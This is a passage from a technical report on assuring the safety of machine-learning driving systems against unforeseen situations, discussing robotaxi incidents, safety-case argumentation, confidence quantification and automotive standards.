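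The full method of Werling and colleagues doesn't rely on independence. They describe how rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance. A Bayesian network can include such shared causes, and engineers can measure each sensor's miss rate separately for stationary objects. This works for causes that somebody has identified. Reliability engineers also have general models in which a share of failures affects several channels at once, but Werling and colleagues note that this share is hard to estimate because failures are rare. They acknowledge that developers may still overlook a hazardous scenario.

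They also recommend training the three channels on separate datasets, which makes the channels less likely to share accidental gaps, such as too few pictures of cyclists at night. But if all three datasets are labelled using the same list of categories, they may all leave out deer. A more useful way to make the channels differ would be to have one detect any solid object.

The voting rule can cancel out this advantage. Suppose a car brakes only when at least two of its three channels detect an obstacle. The lidar channel detects any solid object, while the camera and radar channels track only vehicles and pedestrians. When a deer appears, only the lidar channel detects it, so the car drives on. Engineers could let any single channel stop the car. But if each channel independently gives a false alarm in 1 situation in 1,000, the car would then brake needlessly in about 3 situations in 1,000,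 compared with about 3 in a million under the two-channel rule. A compromise is to slow down when one channel detects an obstacle and make an emergency stop when two do.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A fallback is what the system does when it can't continue its task safely. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a car asks the driver to take over and stops in its lane if she doesn't. Robotaxis have no driver, so they stop, pull over or ask a remote worker for help. In each case, the car is trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. A fallback can work without identifying the unfamiliar object, but something has to trigger it, and the manoeuvre has to be safe in a situation that the car may have misunderstood.

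On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and dragged her along the road in a separate manoeuvre. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, attributes the dragging to the robotaxi's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition.

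The official account agrees. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, it could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said in a statement reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International that the recall followed a new analysis of how the car had responded on 2 October.

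Pedestrians are a familiar kind of object for a robotaxi, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the car's software lost track of a woman after another vehicle hit her, then began to pull over without taking into account that the car had just run someone over. Part of her legs was visible to one of the car's cameras. After a minor bump, pulling over would have been sensible because a car stopped in the road can cause another collision. However, pulling over safely required information about what the car had hit and where that person or object was now, while staying still required much less.

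*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that Cruise could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by making the car wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again. This would probably have worked, since the remote team seems to have realised almost immediately that the car was dragging her. But waiting for confirmation can also cause harm, as it did with Waymo's robotaxis in the same city two years later.

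### Waiting for an answer during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

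Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems at first. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing stops with vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's account, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

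SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

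Waymo already had a rule for dark traffic lights, and its confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, so this was not an unseen kind of situation. The difficulty came from many cars asking for help at once. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each vehicle. The figures in the following example are invented, apart from the number of cars, 829. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If each car asks for help after 30 minutes of driving, the cars make fewer than 28 requests a minute and the waits stay short. If each asks after 15 minutes, the workers can keep only 600 cars moving. At any given time the other 229 are waiting, for almost six minutes each on average.

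The power cut had a similar effect to an object that all three sensor channels miss. Remote help is a good fallback if cars need it at different times, but a power cut affects a whole district at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, a problem that is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car separately. In Fortune (2025), Koopman described the stoppages as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

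Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a district as having no power. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars in a marked district can cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. This should help in the next power cut. It would help less if something else, such as earthquake debris on the streets, made hundreds of cars ask for help, because the new instructions cover only dark traffic lights.

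### How cautious should a car be?

The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at the city's hearing, a Waymo manager attributed the problem partly to the system's "cautious approach" to dark intersections. Caution can also cause collisions. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind. Werling and colleagues describe the same conflict in design, where making a car react more readily in one dangerous scenario can increase the risk of false reactions during the whole drive.

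A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an emergency stop does an average harm c, mostly through rear-end collisions, and hitting a dangerous object does harm H. If the object is dangerous with probability p and stopping always prevents the collision, the car should stop when pH > c, or

p > c ÷ H.

If hitting the object is 1,000 times as harmful as an emergency stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. Slowing down gently might do a tenth as much harm as an emergency stop and prevent half the harm from a collision. If so, slowing down is better than driving on whenever p is above 0.02 per cent.

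About one in 527 alarms from the novelty detector described earlier was correct. If a quarter of new objects are dangerous, the probability of danger after an alarm is about 0.05 per cent, which is enough to justify slowing down but not an emergency stop. Even gentle slowing would become tiresome with a false alarm every two minutes, and Werling and colleagues point out that automated driving can improve road safety only if people use it.

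The harm from stopping also depends on where the car is and how many others have stopped. One robotaxi waiting on an empty street does almost no harm, while one in front of a fire station could lead to deaths. When hundreds of cars stop at once, each further stop may do more damage than the one before, which is a reason to let cars proceed more readily. But a sudden rise in requests for help could mean that the streets are flooding, in which case the cars should stop. The operator has to find out why the cars are stopping before it tells the whole fleet to drive on.

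## What should a safety case say about what nobody has thought of?

Even if the makers of the camera car give it a free-space guard, a novelty detector and a low top speed, they still have to convince others that it is safe. They do this in the safety case, where each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. They can't claim that the car stops for deer until someone has thought of deer, so they need another way to deal with kinds of situation they haven't considered.

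### Where a deer would break the argument

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, set out a typical argument for a function that uses machine learning. At the top is the claim that the model fulfils its safety contract often enough. Five narrower claims support it, and an overlooked deer affects each of them differently:

| Claim about | What the developers have to show | What the deer does to it |
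|---|---|---|
| Specification | They have defined the domain well enough, the safety requirements are complete, and they know the model's weaknesses well enough for the rest of the car to compensate. | Breaks it, because the description of the domain omits animals. |
| Data | The training and test data represent the domain, and the labels are accurate. | Breaks it, because labellers marked any deer as background. |
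| Design | The chosen type of model suits the task, and other parts of the car limit the harm from its remaining errors. | Breaks it if the car relies on a novelty detector that misses the deer. A free-space guard may save it. |
| Performance | Tests show that the model meets each requirement. | Leaves it apparently intact, because no requirement mentions animals. |
| Operation | The car and its operator can detect and correct problems that appear in use. | Breaks it if nobody notices the miss. |

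The claim about performance could mislead a reviewer most easily, because the car would still hit the deer even if the developers had run every test correctly and reported every result honestly.

The claims also depend on one another. In an analysis of pedestrian recognition, Burton and Herd trace part of the doubt about novelty detection to the description of the domain, because developers can't say exactly what is new unless they can say exactly what is familiar. A gap in the first row of the table can therefore weaken most of the rows below it. In a talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton described a related "specification paradox", in which developers use machine learning because they can't fully specify a behaviour, but then have to specify the conditions under which the learned behaviour is safe.

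### Grading the steps of the argument

Burton and Herd examine the safety argument with a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. The method separates the safety argument from a second argument about how much to trust it. Reviewers mark the points where the safety argument relies on an assertion, and Burton and Herd distinguish three types. An assertion about context is that an assumption is appropriate, for example that road users are cars or pedestrians. An assertion about evidence is that a test result is trustworthy and sufficient for the claim it supports. An assertion about inference is that the narrower claims, if true, are enough to establish the broader claim.

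For each marked point, the developers have to justify the assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why they are not a concern. They can grade the doubts with Dow's levels, which run from randomness in the world (level 1) to ignorance of the structure behind it (level 4). Suppose the camera car's classifier has passed 99.5 per cent of its tests. A confidence interval for that rate deals with levels 1 and 2, but it doesn't show whether the test images represent real traffic (level 3) or whether the two categories suit the road (level 4). Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels, so a narrow confidence interval can't make up for ignorance at level 4.

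At level 4, developers cannot give reliable numbers, because they are unsure of both the list of possible outcomes and the process that produces them. Even the Good–Turing estimate of new kinds relies on assumptions about structure. But a team may still reasonably judge that its description of a fenced car park is more complete than its description of a city, without being able to say by how much.

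Burton and Herd suggest three ways to reduce this doubt in pedestrian recognition:

- Change the requirement so that the system has to detect every obstacle, human or not.
- Make stricter assumptions about the environment, which in practice means a narrower domain.
- Keep collecting observations in use to check the description of the domain.

The first is the most useful for handling the deer, because developers no longer have to define a pedestrian completely. They still have to define an obstacle, which smoke or a fire hose could make difficult.

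Burton and Herd concluded in 2023 that a convincing safety argument may be possible if either the system or its environment and task are well understood. They did not think the methods available then could establish an acceptably low risk if both were highly uncertain. That appears to be the situation for a neural network that drives on open city streets, unless its developers restrict the task or surround the network with components they understand better.

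### Putting the doubts into numbers

Some of the doubts above level 2 can still enter a calculation. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024) criticises developers' reliance on single figures such as accuracy and recall to judge safety requirements, and turns to subjective logic, an extension of probability theory. An opinion in subjective logic consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r passes and s failures,

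b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies these formulas to a cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives b = 0.9558, d = 0.0434 and u = 0.0008. The uncertainty is tiny because there were so many tests. The analysts then add uncertainty by hand, for instance because they don't know enough about the dataset's quality.

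In an example based on Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), a model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a rate of 99.5 per cent, against a target of 98 per cent. With so many tests, the lower 95 per cent bound is about 99.4 per cent. Allowing for doubts about the labels and about how well the tests represent real use lowers the estimate to 98.76 per cent and the lower bound to below 98 per cent. With the same test results, the model no longer meets the target with the required confidence.

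A simple calculation shows how little doubt is needed. Subjective logic turns an opinion into a single estimate by adding a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief. If the analysts raise u to about 0.015 and shrink b and d in proportion, b is about 0.980 and the estimate is

0.980 + 0.015 ÷ 2 ≈ 98.76%.

A team would have an uncertainty of 0.015 after about 130 tests. Doubting the data by 1.5 per cent therefore gives 40,000 tests the weight of about 130, and the lower bound falls to about 97 per cent.

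Developers can measure part of the uncertainty about labels. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) includes the probability of a labelling error in the estimated failure rate. It uses the conservative assumption that every wrong label corresponds to a dangerous failure that was counted as a success in testing. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a measured failure rate of 0.5 per cent rises to as much as 1.5 per cent.

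This paper counts a label as wrong if it differs from what one would expect given the model's purpose, so "background" is a wrong label for a deer in the lane. The label error rate could therefore include unseen kinds in principle, but developers would probably estimate it by having a second group check a sample of labels. If that group followed the same instructions, it would also approve "background".

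All the evidence in these calculations comes from the existing categories. The 40,000 passes and failures are results on cars and pedestrians, and the extra uncertainty reflects doubts that the analysts already had. The analysts could raise u further to allow for things they haven't considered, but they couldn't work out from the tests how much to raise it.

A formula for the strength of evidence makes this limit clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a measure devised by Good, who also published the Good–Turing estimate. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

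log (P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)).

Let C be the claim that the camera car's categories cover everything it has to brake for, and let E be its 99.5 per cent pass rate on images of cars and pedestrians. The classifier would do equally well on these images whether or not deer live beside the road. E is therefore equally probable whether C is true or false, so the logarithm is zero. The test provides no evidence that the list of categories is complete, although it is strong evidence that the car recognises pedestrians.

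Asking local drivers gives better evidence. Suppose they would report nothing new with probability 0.9 if the list were complete and 0.3 if it were not. Their silence would then triple the odds that the list is complete, raising an initial confidence of 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The 0.3 is the weak point because it has to average over every way the list could be incomplete. If the missing kind is one that no driver has ever met, their silence is not evidence that the list is complete.

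### Recording the objections

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires a team to look for reasons why its own argument might fail. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls these reasons defeaters and distinguishes two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false, such as a recording in which the camera car fails to brake for a deer. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, a reviewer might object that every test drive ended before dusk, in which case the drives would not show that the car is safe, even if it is.

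Bloomfield and Rushby first check whether a case's reasoning is valid and its evidence suitable, then examine possible defeaters, and only then consider putting a number on their confidence. The team has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. It concludes that if the team can neither remove nor reduce a significant doubt about such a claim, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

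A claim about "all novel attacks" poses the same difficulty as one about "everything on the road", because nobody can list what it covers. A reviewer can always object that there may be a kind of situation nobody has thought of, and no amount of evidence fully refutes this. No safety case for an open road could succeed if this objection always counted as a significant doubt, but raising it would be pointless if the team always dismissed it. The team can make the objection useful by replacing it with narrower questions that can be answered, such as whether anyone who lives along the route read the description of the domain, whether the test cars are still recording new kinds of object at the same rate as last year, and whether the car stops for things it can't classify.

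Residual doubts about unseen kinds are especially hard to handle under Assurance 2.0. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the team may accept a doubt only after showing that it poses negligible risk, and the argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. A deer sighting would change it, so the argument is indefeasible only if such a sighting isn't credible. A team in Bavaria could hardly claim that about deer, but a hospital in 2018 could fairly have claimed it about COVID-19.

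Counting defeaters doesn't remove the difficulty. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. A team that has resolved all 12 of its defeaters scores 12|12. If it then thinks of deer and adds them as a defeater, the score drops to 12|13, although the car is no more dangerous and the team understands it better. A perfect score may simply mean that the team stopped looking early. The measure also doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add.

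### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support, so they may give too much weight to favourable evidence and never look for evidence against it. This confirmation bias is particularly harmful for kinds of situation absent from training, because a team can leave them out of the case without having to explain away any test results.

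Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that this is a valid concern, since human judgement is fallible. They propose debating the case sceptically and recording doubts as defeaters, along with how the team dealt with them, so that later reviewers can see what the developers considered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a more active version, in which people write counterclaims and even whole counter-cases. For the camera car, one group might have to argue that the car is unsafe on country roads, which would give its members a reason to drive there at dusk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias in the case as a possible defeater.

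Some engineers prefer eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons why a safety case's top claim could be false and try to refute each one. This makes it harder to present only favorable evidence, but they can refute only the reasons they have thought of.

A rival group is more willing than the developers to look for problems, but it may overlook the same ones unless it includes people with different experience, such as local drivers.

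### Managing the gaps

Engineers also describe missing knowledge as an assurance deficit. *Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, accepts that some deficits will always remain because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its environment. It gives four ways to manage a known deficit: change the design or its requirements, restrict the system's operation, gather more information, or accept the risk. The operator may be able to relax restrictions as it learns more from use, so that confidence grows without exposing people to an intolerable risk.

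The guidance applies to deficits that somebody has identified. A team that has never thought of deer can't choose among the four options for deer, but it can write down a more general deficit, "we don't know which kinds of object our description omits", and manage that one. It can change the design by adding a free-space guard, restrict operation with a low speed limit, and gather information by going on a drive with local residents. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk.

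### A sample claim

The camera car's developers might write the following entry. It uses the earlier example, in which test cars recorded 20,000 unusual encounters in 10 million km and 60 kinds of encounter appeared only once. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | On city streets, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, kinds of object or situation missing from both the training data and the domain description cause no more than one collision per 10 million km. |
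| **Evidence** | The car meets a new kind at most once per 125,000 km, according to the count from the test drives. On a test track, it avoided all 600 unfamiliar objects that people outside the team chose. Road workers, ambulance crews and residents have reviewed the domain description. |
| **Conditions** | The streets in service resemble the test streets. New kinds on these streets are no harder to avoid than the 600 objects. |
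| **Defeater** | All 600 objects were solid. The car may respond differently to smoke or floodwater. |
| **Response** | The car stops if it can't confirm that the space ahead is free, and it did so in all 50 trials with smoke. The team has not tested floodwater, so the cars stay off the road during flood warnings. |
| **Residual doubt** | The figures don't cover kinds that none of the car's sensors can register, or kinds that first appear after the tests. The head of safety accepts this doubt for 100 cars and will review it after 5 million km. |

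At the upper end of the Good–Turing range, 0.4 per cent of unusual encounters are of a new kind. With one unusual encounter per 500 km, a new kind appears once every 125,000 km. After 600 trials without a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 3 ÷ 600, or 1 in 200. Multiplying this chance by the rate of new kinds gives at most one collision per 25 million km, which leaves a margin below the claimed limit.

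There is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true share of new kinds lies above the range, and a 5 per cent chance that the bound from the track is wrong. Adding the two chances leaves at least 92.5 per cent confidence in the result, as long as both conditions hold. Whether they hold is again a question about structure. The second is especially uncertain because people who set out to choose unfamiliar objects may choose large and colourful ones, which are much easier to detect than a grey cable hanging at windscreen height.

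The head of safety can't show that the residual doubt poses negligible risk, so a strict reader of Assurance 2.0 might reject the entry. The limit of 100 cars partly answers this objection because it restricts how many people are exposed to the danger before the review, though it doesn't make the danger less likely per kilometre. If each car drives 250 km a day, the fleet covers 5 million km in 200 days, so a kind of situation that caused a collision every million km would cause about five collisions before the review.

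### How much can developers claim?

One position is that a safety case should explicitly claim that the developers have dealt with ontological uncertainty. Rushby's slides, *Indefeasible Assurance*, take a similar approach to hazards. An argument that covers every hazard the team has found may still have a gap, because the team may have missed some. Rushby fills the gap with a claim that the team has found every hazard, supported by evidence about the method of analysis, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked in the past. Reviewers can then weigh that evidence. Rushby expects some people to suspect that this is a trick, and he denies that it is.

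Turning a silent assumption into an explicit claim is useful because people can then challenge it. But the evidence for the claim mostly shows effort. A diligent team in Stuttgart could follow a respected method step by step and still omit kangaroos. A method's past effectiveness is better evidence, although its record with aircraft or ordinary cars may be a poor guide to how well it works for driverless ones.

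A second position is to accept a bound on the probability of failure. In their report on AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assurance requires a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, the bound is typically less than one failure in a billion demands. They don't expect testing to establish such a figure, which also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. This bound is part of the claim, as is the limit of one collision per 10 million km in the sample, whereas the 92.5 per cent expresses how strongly the team believes the claim.

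Critics reply that such figures are too uncertain. Burton and Herd point out that methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument need reliable confidence values for its parts, and that these values depend on subjective judgement. Graydon and Holloway, whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, think the numbers give a false sense of precision.

The rules for combining the values add to the problem. Suppose a team is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims about specification, data, design, performance and operation. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If the doubts never overlap, it is 75 per cent. If the claims can only be false together, because of a single gap such as the missing deer, it is 95 per cent. The team can't choose between these results without knowing what might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby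 used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts, but found that the results became very low near the top of an argument and hardly reflected the argument's content. In their newer method, the formula depends on how the narrower claims relate to one another.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of numbers, though only one of their two historical examples supports it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and this hidden disagreement contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Because numbers can hide ignorance, Bloomfield and Rushby keep them as an additional check, after the logic and the defeaters.

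The positions are easier to reconcile if the team separates the claim that all collisions, including those involving unseen kinds of situation, stay below a limit from the claim that the list of kinds is complete. Test driving can support the first if the limit isn't too strict, but no comparable evidence supports a probability for the second. It seems best to give a number for the first, describe in words the search that supports the second, and state separately which kinds of situation neither would cover. Burton and Herd similarly expect that, before release, developers may be able to argue only qualitatively that no unknown unknowns remain, and that accident rates in use will provide indirect evidence later.

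Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Assurance 2.0 leaves this to the people who apply it, because the thresholds depend on the system and on the risks of releasing it. If the camera car's developers set their own threshold, they can calculate 92.5 per cent first and then choose a threshold of 90 per cent, knowing that they meet it.

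## What do standards and regulators ask for?

The head of safety's decision to accept a residual doubt about unseen kinds of situation is rarely final. An authority may have to approve the car, and a court may later ask whether its makers followed recognised practice. Type-approval rules and laws bind the makers directly. Most technical standards are voluntary, but Burton and McDermid point out that a published international standard can count as the lower bound of best practice when liability is in question.

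The makers of the camera car need to know whether each document deals with kinds of situation absent from training, what evidence it requires, whether it sets a threshold, and what they must do after release.

### How ISO 21448 reduces unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 deals with unknown hazardous scenarios mainly by turning them into known ones. The ISO (2021) draft called them "Area 3", after their place in the diagram of scenario groups. For the camera car, the process runs roughly as follows:

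1. The developers specify the function and its operational design domain. They identify the hazards it could cause, such as failing to brake, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. They look for weaknesses in the specification and the components, and for triggering conditions that could expose them. At this stage they might find that low sun blinds the camera.
3. They change the design or restrict where and when the car may drive.
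4. They test the known hazardous scenarios to check that these changes work.
5. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving long distances on public roads, and evaluate the risk from those that remain.
6. They weigh all the results and recommend for or against release.
7. After release, they observe the cars in use and resolve any safety problems they find.

If a test car fails to brake for a deer in step 5, the developers go back to step 2 with a new triggering condition. Once they have fixed the problem, a deer in the lane is a known scenario that no longer causes hazardous behaviour.

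The standard therefore covers unseen kinds, but only as part of a larger group that also includes unexpected combinations of familiar things. In step 5, a team could find fifty new triggering conditions, all to do with light, rain and parked vans, and reasonably report progress, yet learn little about whether its list of road users is complete.

Burton and McDermid object that the standard considers only the probability of unknown triggering conditions. It doesn't address resilience, a system's ability to cope with events nobody foresaw. In their view, a safety argument should cover both, so the makers of the camera car would have to show that surprises like the deer are rare and that the car can cope with some of them.

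### How few unknown scenarios are few enough?

Step 5 ends with a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Burton and McDermid criticise ISO 21448 for giving no guidance on how to set a quantitative criterion for that judgement, even though a complex system will always have some unknown triggering conditions.

One general principle for setting such a limit, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. In the motorway example given earlier, human drivers caused 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so GAMAB would give an automated car the same limit. Suppose the developers estimate that the weaknesses they know about will cause 100. That leaves 50 for everything they don't know about. The principle sets only the total, so the amount left for unknown weaknesses depends on the developers' estimate, which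 may be wrong. If the known weaknesses actually cause 140, only 10 are left.

Showing that a car meets the limit is harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 50 per billion hours, testers would need about 60 million hours of driving without a severe injury from an unknown scenario, by the rule for test drives without an event. Ten thousand cars driving two hours a day would take more than eight years to drive that many hours.

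Burton and McDermid doubt that any single figure is enough. Developers have difficulty showing that they have met it, conditions vary too much within the domain for test results to generalise, and both the car and its surroundings change. They want separate criteria for different scenarios, which the industry should standardise, and targets that regulators adjust as the number of cars grows. Such criteria would still not cover the deer, which is not part of any listed scenario.

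ISO is working on a second edition to replace the 2022 edition. According to ISO (2026), it had reached stage 20.20 on 3 July 2026, meaning that a working group had begun to study a first draft. The draft's scope describes a general argument framework and guidance, as does the ISO page for the current edition. It is too early to tell whether the new edition will explain how to set the acceptable level.

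One numerical target already existed when Burton and McDermid made their criticism. They cite the European Union's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles for a figure of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in ten million hours. The rules combine fixed test scenarios with a review of the manufacturer's safety concept. The European Union explains in the preamble that automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Such a target is a total, so developers still have to decide how much of it to reserve for unknown scenarios.

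### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary written a month earlier, describes two texts with largely the same technical content. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and EU members, and it binds them once they apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country in that group decides whether to turn it into law.

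The binding text was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted, and enters into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told the news agency AFP he expects this to happen in January 2027.

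Both texts rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. When Japan's representative presented them in March, he said they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and the authority audits their scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

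Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* gives the central principle that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard covers unseen kinds of situation better than a list of tests could. A careful driver who has never met a kangaroo still brakes for one, so a car that drives into it fails the standard even if its makers never considered kangaroos. Inside Global Tech gives the example of a requirement to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects", which also applies whether or not an object is on a list of labels.

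An authority can apply the comparison to each kind of situation or to driving as a whole. Suppose that over a certain distance careful drivers have 10 collisions with animals and 90 others, while an automated car has 40 with animals and 20 others. The car has fewer collisions overall, 60 instead of 100, but four times as many with animals. An authority that compares only totals would approve the car even if it couldn't recognise deer. Comparing each kind of situation separately would reveal the problem, but only if the authority knew which kinds to check.

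After release, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events. A guidance document will explain what counts as one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft that was due to go before the UN working party in mid-September. One proposed amendment, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, would include performance problems triggered by events "beyond expected variability", a phrase that would fit most kinds of situation absent from training. But the same amendment would delete the references to reduced safety margins. Manufacturers might then conclude that they don't have to report an event in which a car noticed a deer late and stopped just short of it.

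### Other standards for automated vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach of ISO 21448 and of ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, to components that use artificial intelligence. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the trained component from those for the vehicle, specify the data it needs, and support the result with an argument. The acceptable failure rate also comes from the vehicle's requirements, so the specification contains no general figure. In 2023, Burton and McDermid expected the specification to narrow the gap between public expectations and technical standards, but thought developers would still need more specific guidance for each use and each type of model.

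ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the whole automated vehicle. It applies to cars that drive themselves within a stated domain, including those that hand control back to a person when they leave that domain. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it leaves manufacturers to justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

UL 4600 is a standard from the American safety organisation UL, with a third edition published in 2023. It addresses doubt more directly than the other documents discussed here. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the case must address or explain why they don't apply. The case should also cover unknowns as well as the hazards the team has found. To help with this, the standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. For the camera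 car, one indicator might count how often the radar registers a large object that the classifier reported as "none". Deer could raise this count before anybody had thought of them as a hazard. The standard sets no limit on collisions, and its lists, like any taxonomy, are limited by what people knew when they wrote them.

### Guidance for other autonomous systems

The University of York has published two guides that apply beyond cars. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component in six stages: its role in the system, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers produce part of the safety argument at each stage. In the data stage, they must show that their data are complete. They judge this against the requirements and the description of the domain, so if both omit animals, a dataset without deer can pass.

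SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. One of its stages requires developers to plan for operation outside the defined context, in conditions they did not design for. For example, a self-driving car might pull over when it leaves the mapped area. The plan works only if the car can detect that it is outside its context. If the car meets a deer on a dry street in daylight, the deer is the only sign that it has left that context.

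The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, comes closest to requiring that systems handle kinds of situation absent from training. Its objective ARC1-2 reads: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This is a goal for the system's behaviour, so a novelty detector that flags the deer doesn't meet it if the car then drives on. A free-space guard that stops the car could meet it without recognising anything new. The objective is less helpful when an input looks consistent with training. An X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 may look so much like ordinary pneumonia that neither the classifier nor a tester would flag it as inconsistent.

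The Club groups its objectives into three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the complete platform, such as a car. ARC1-2 is at the architecture level, where the aim is mostly to tolerate faults, while at the computation level it is mostly to prevent them. Users have to provide evidence that they meet each objective, or argue why a superficial treatment is enough in their case. The suggested methods are only examples, and users have to interpret words such as "appropriate" and justify their interpretation. Several projects had applied the objectives by 2022, but the Club acknowledged that the justification for them was still more theoretical than practical, and did not regard them as "proven through use".

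### Aviation, medicine and nuclear power

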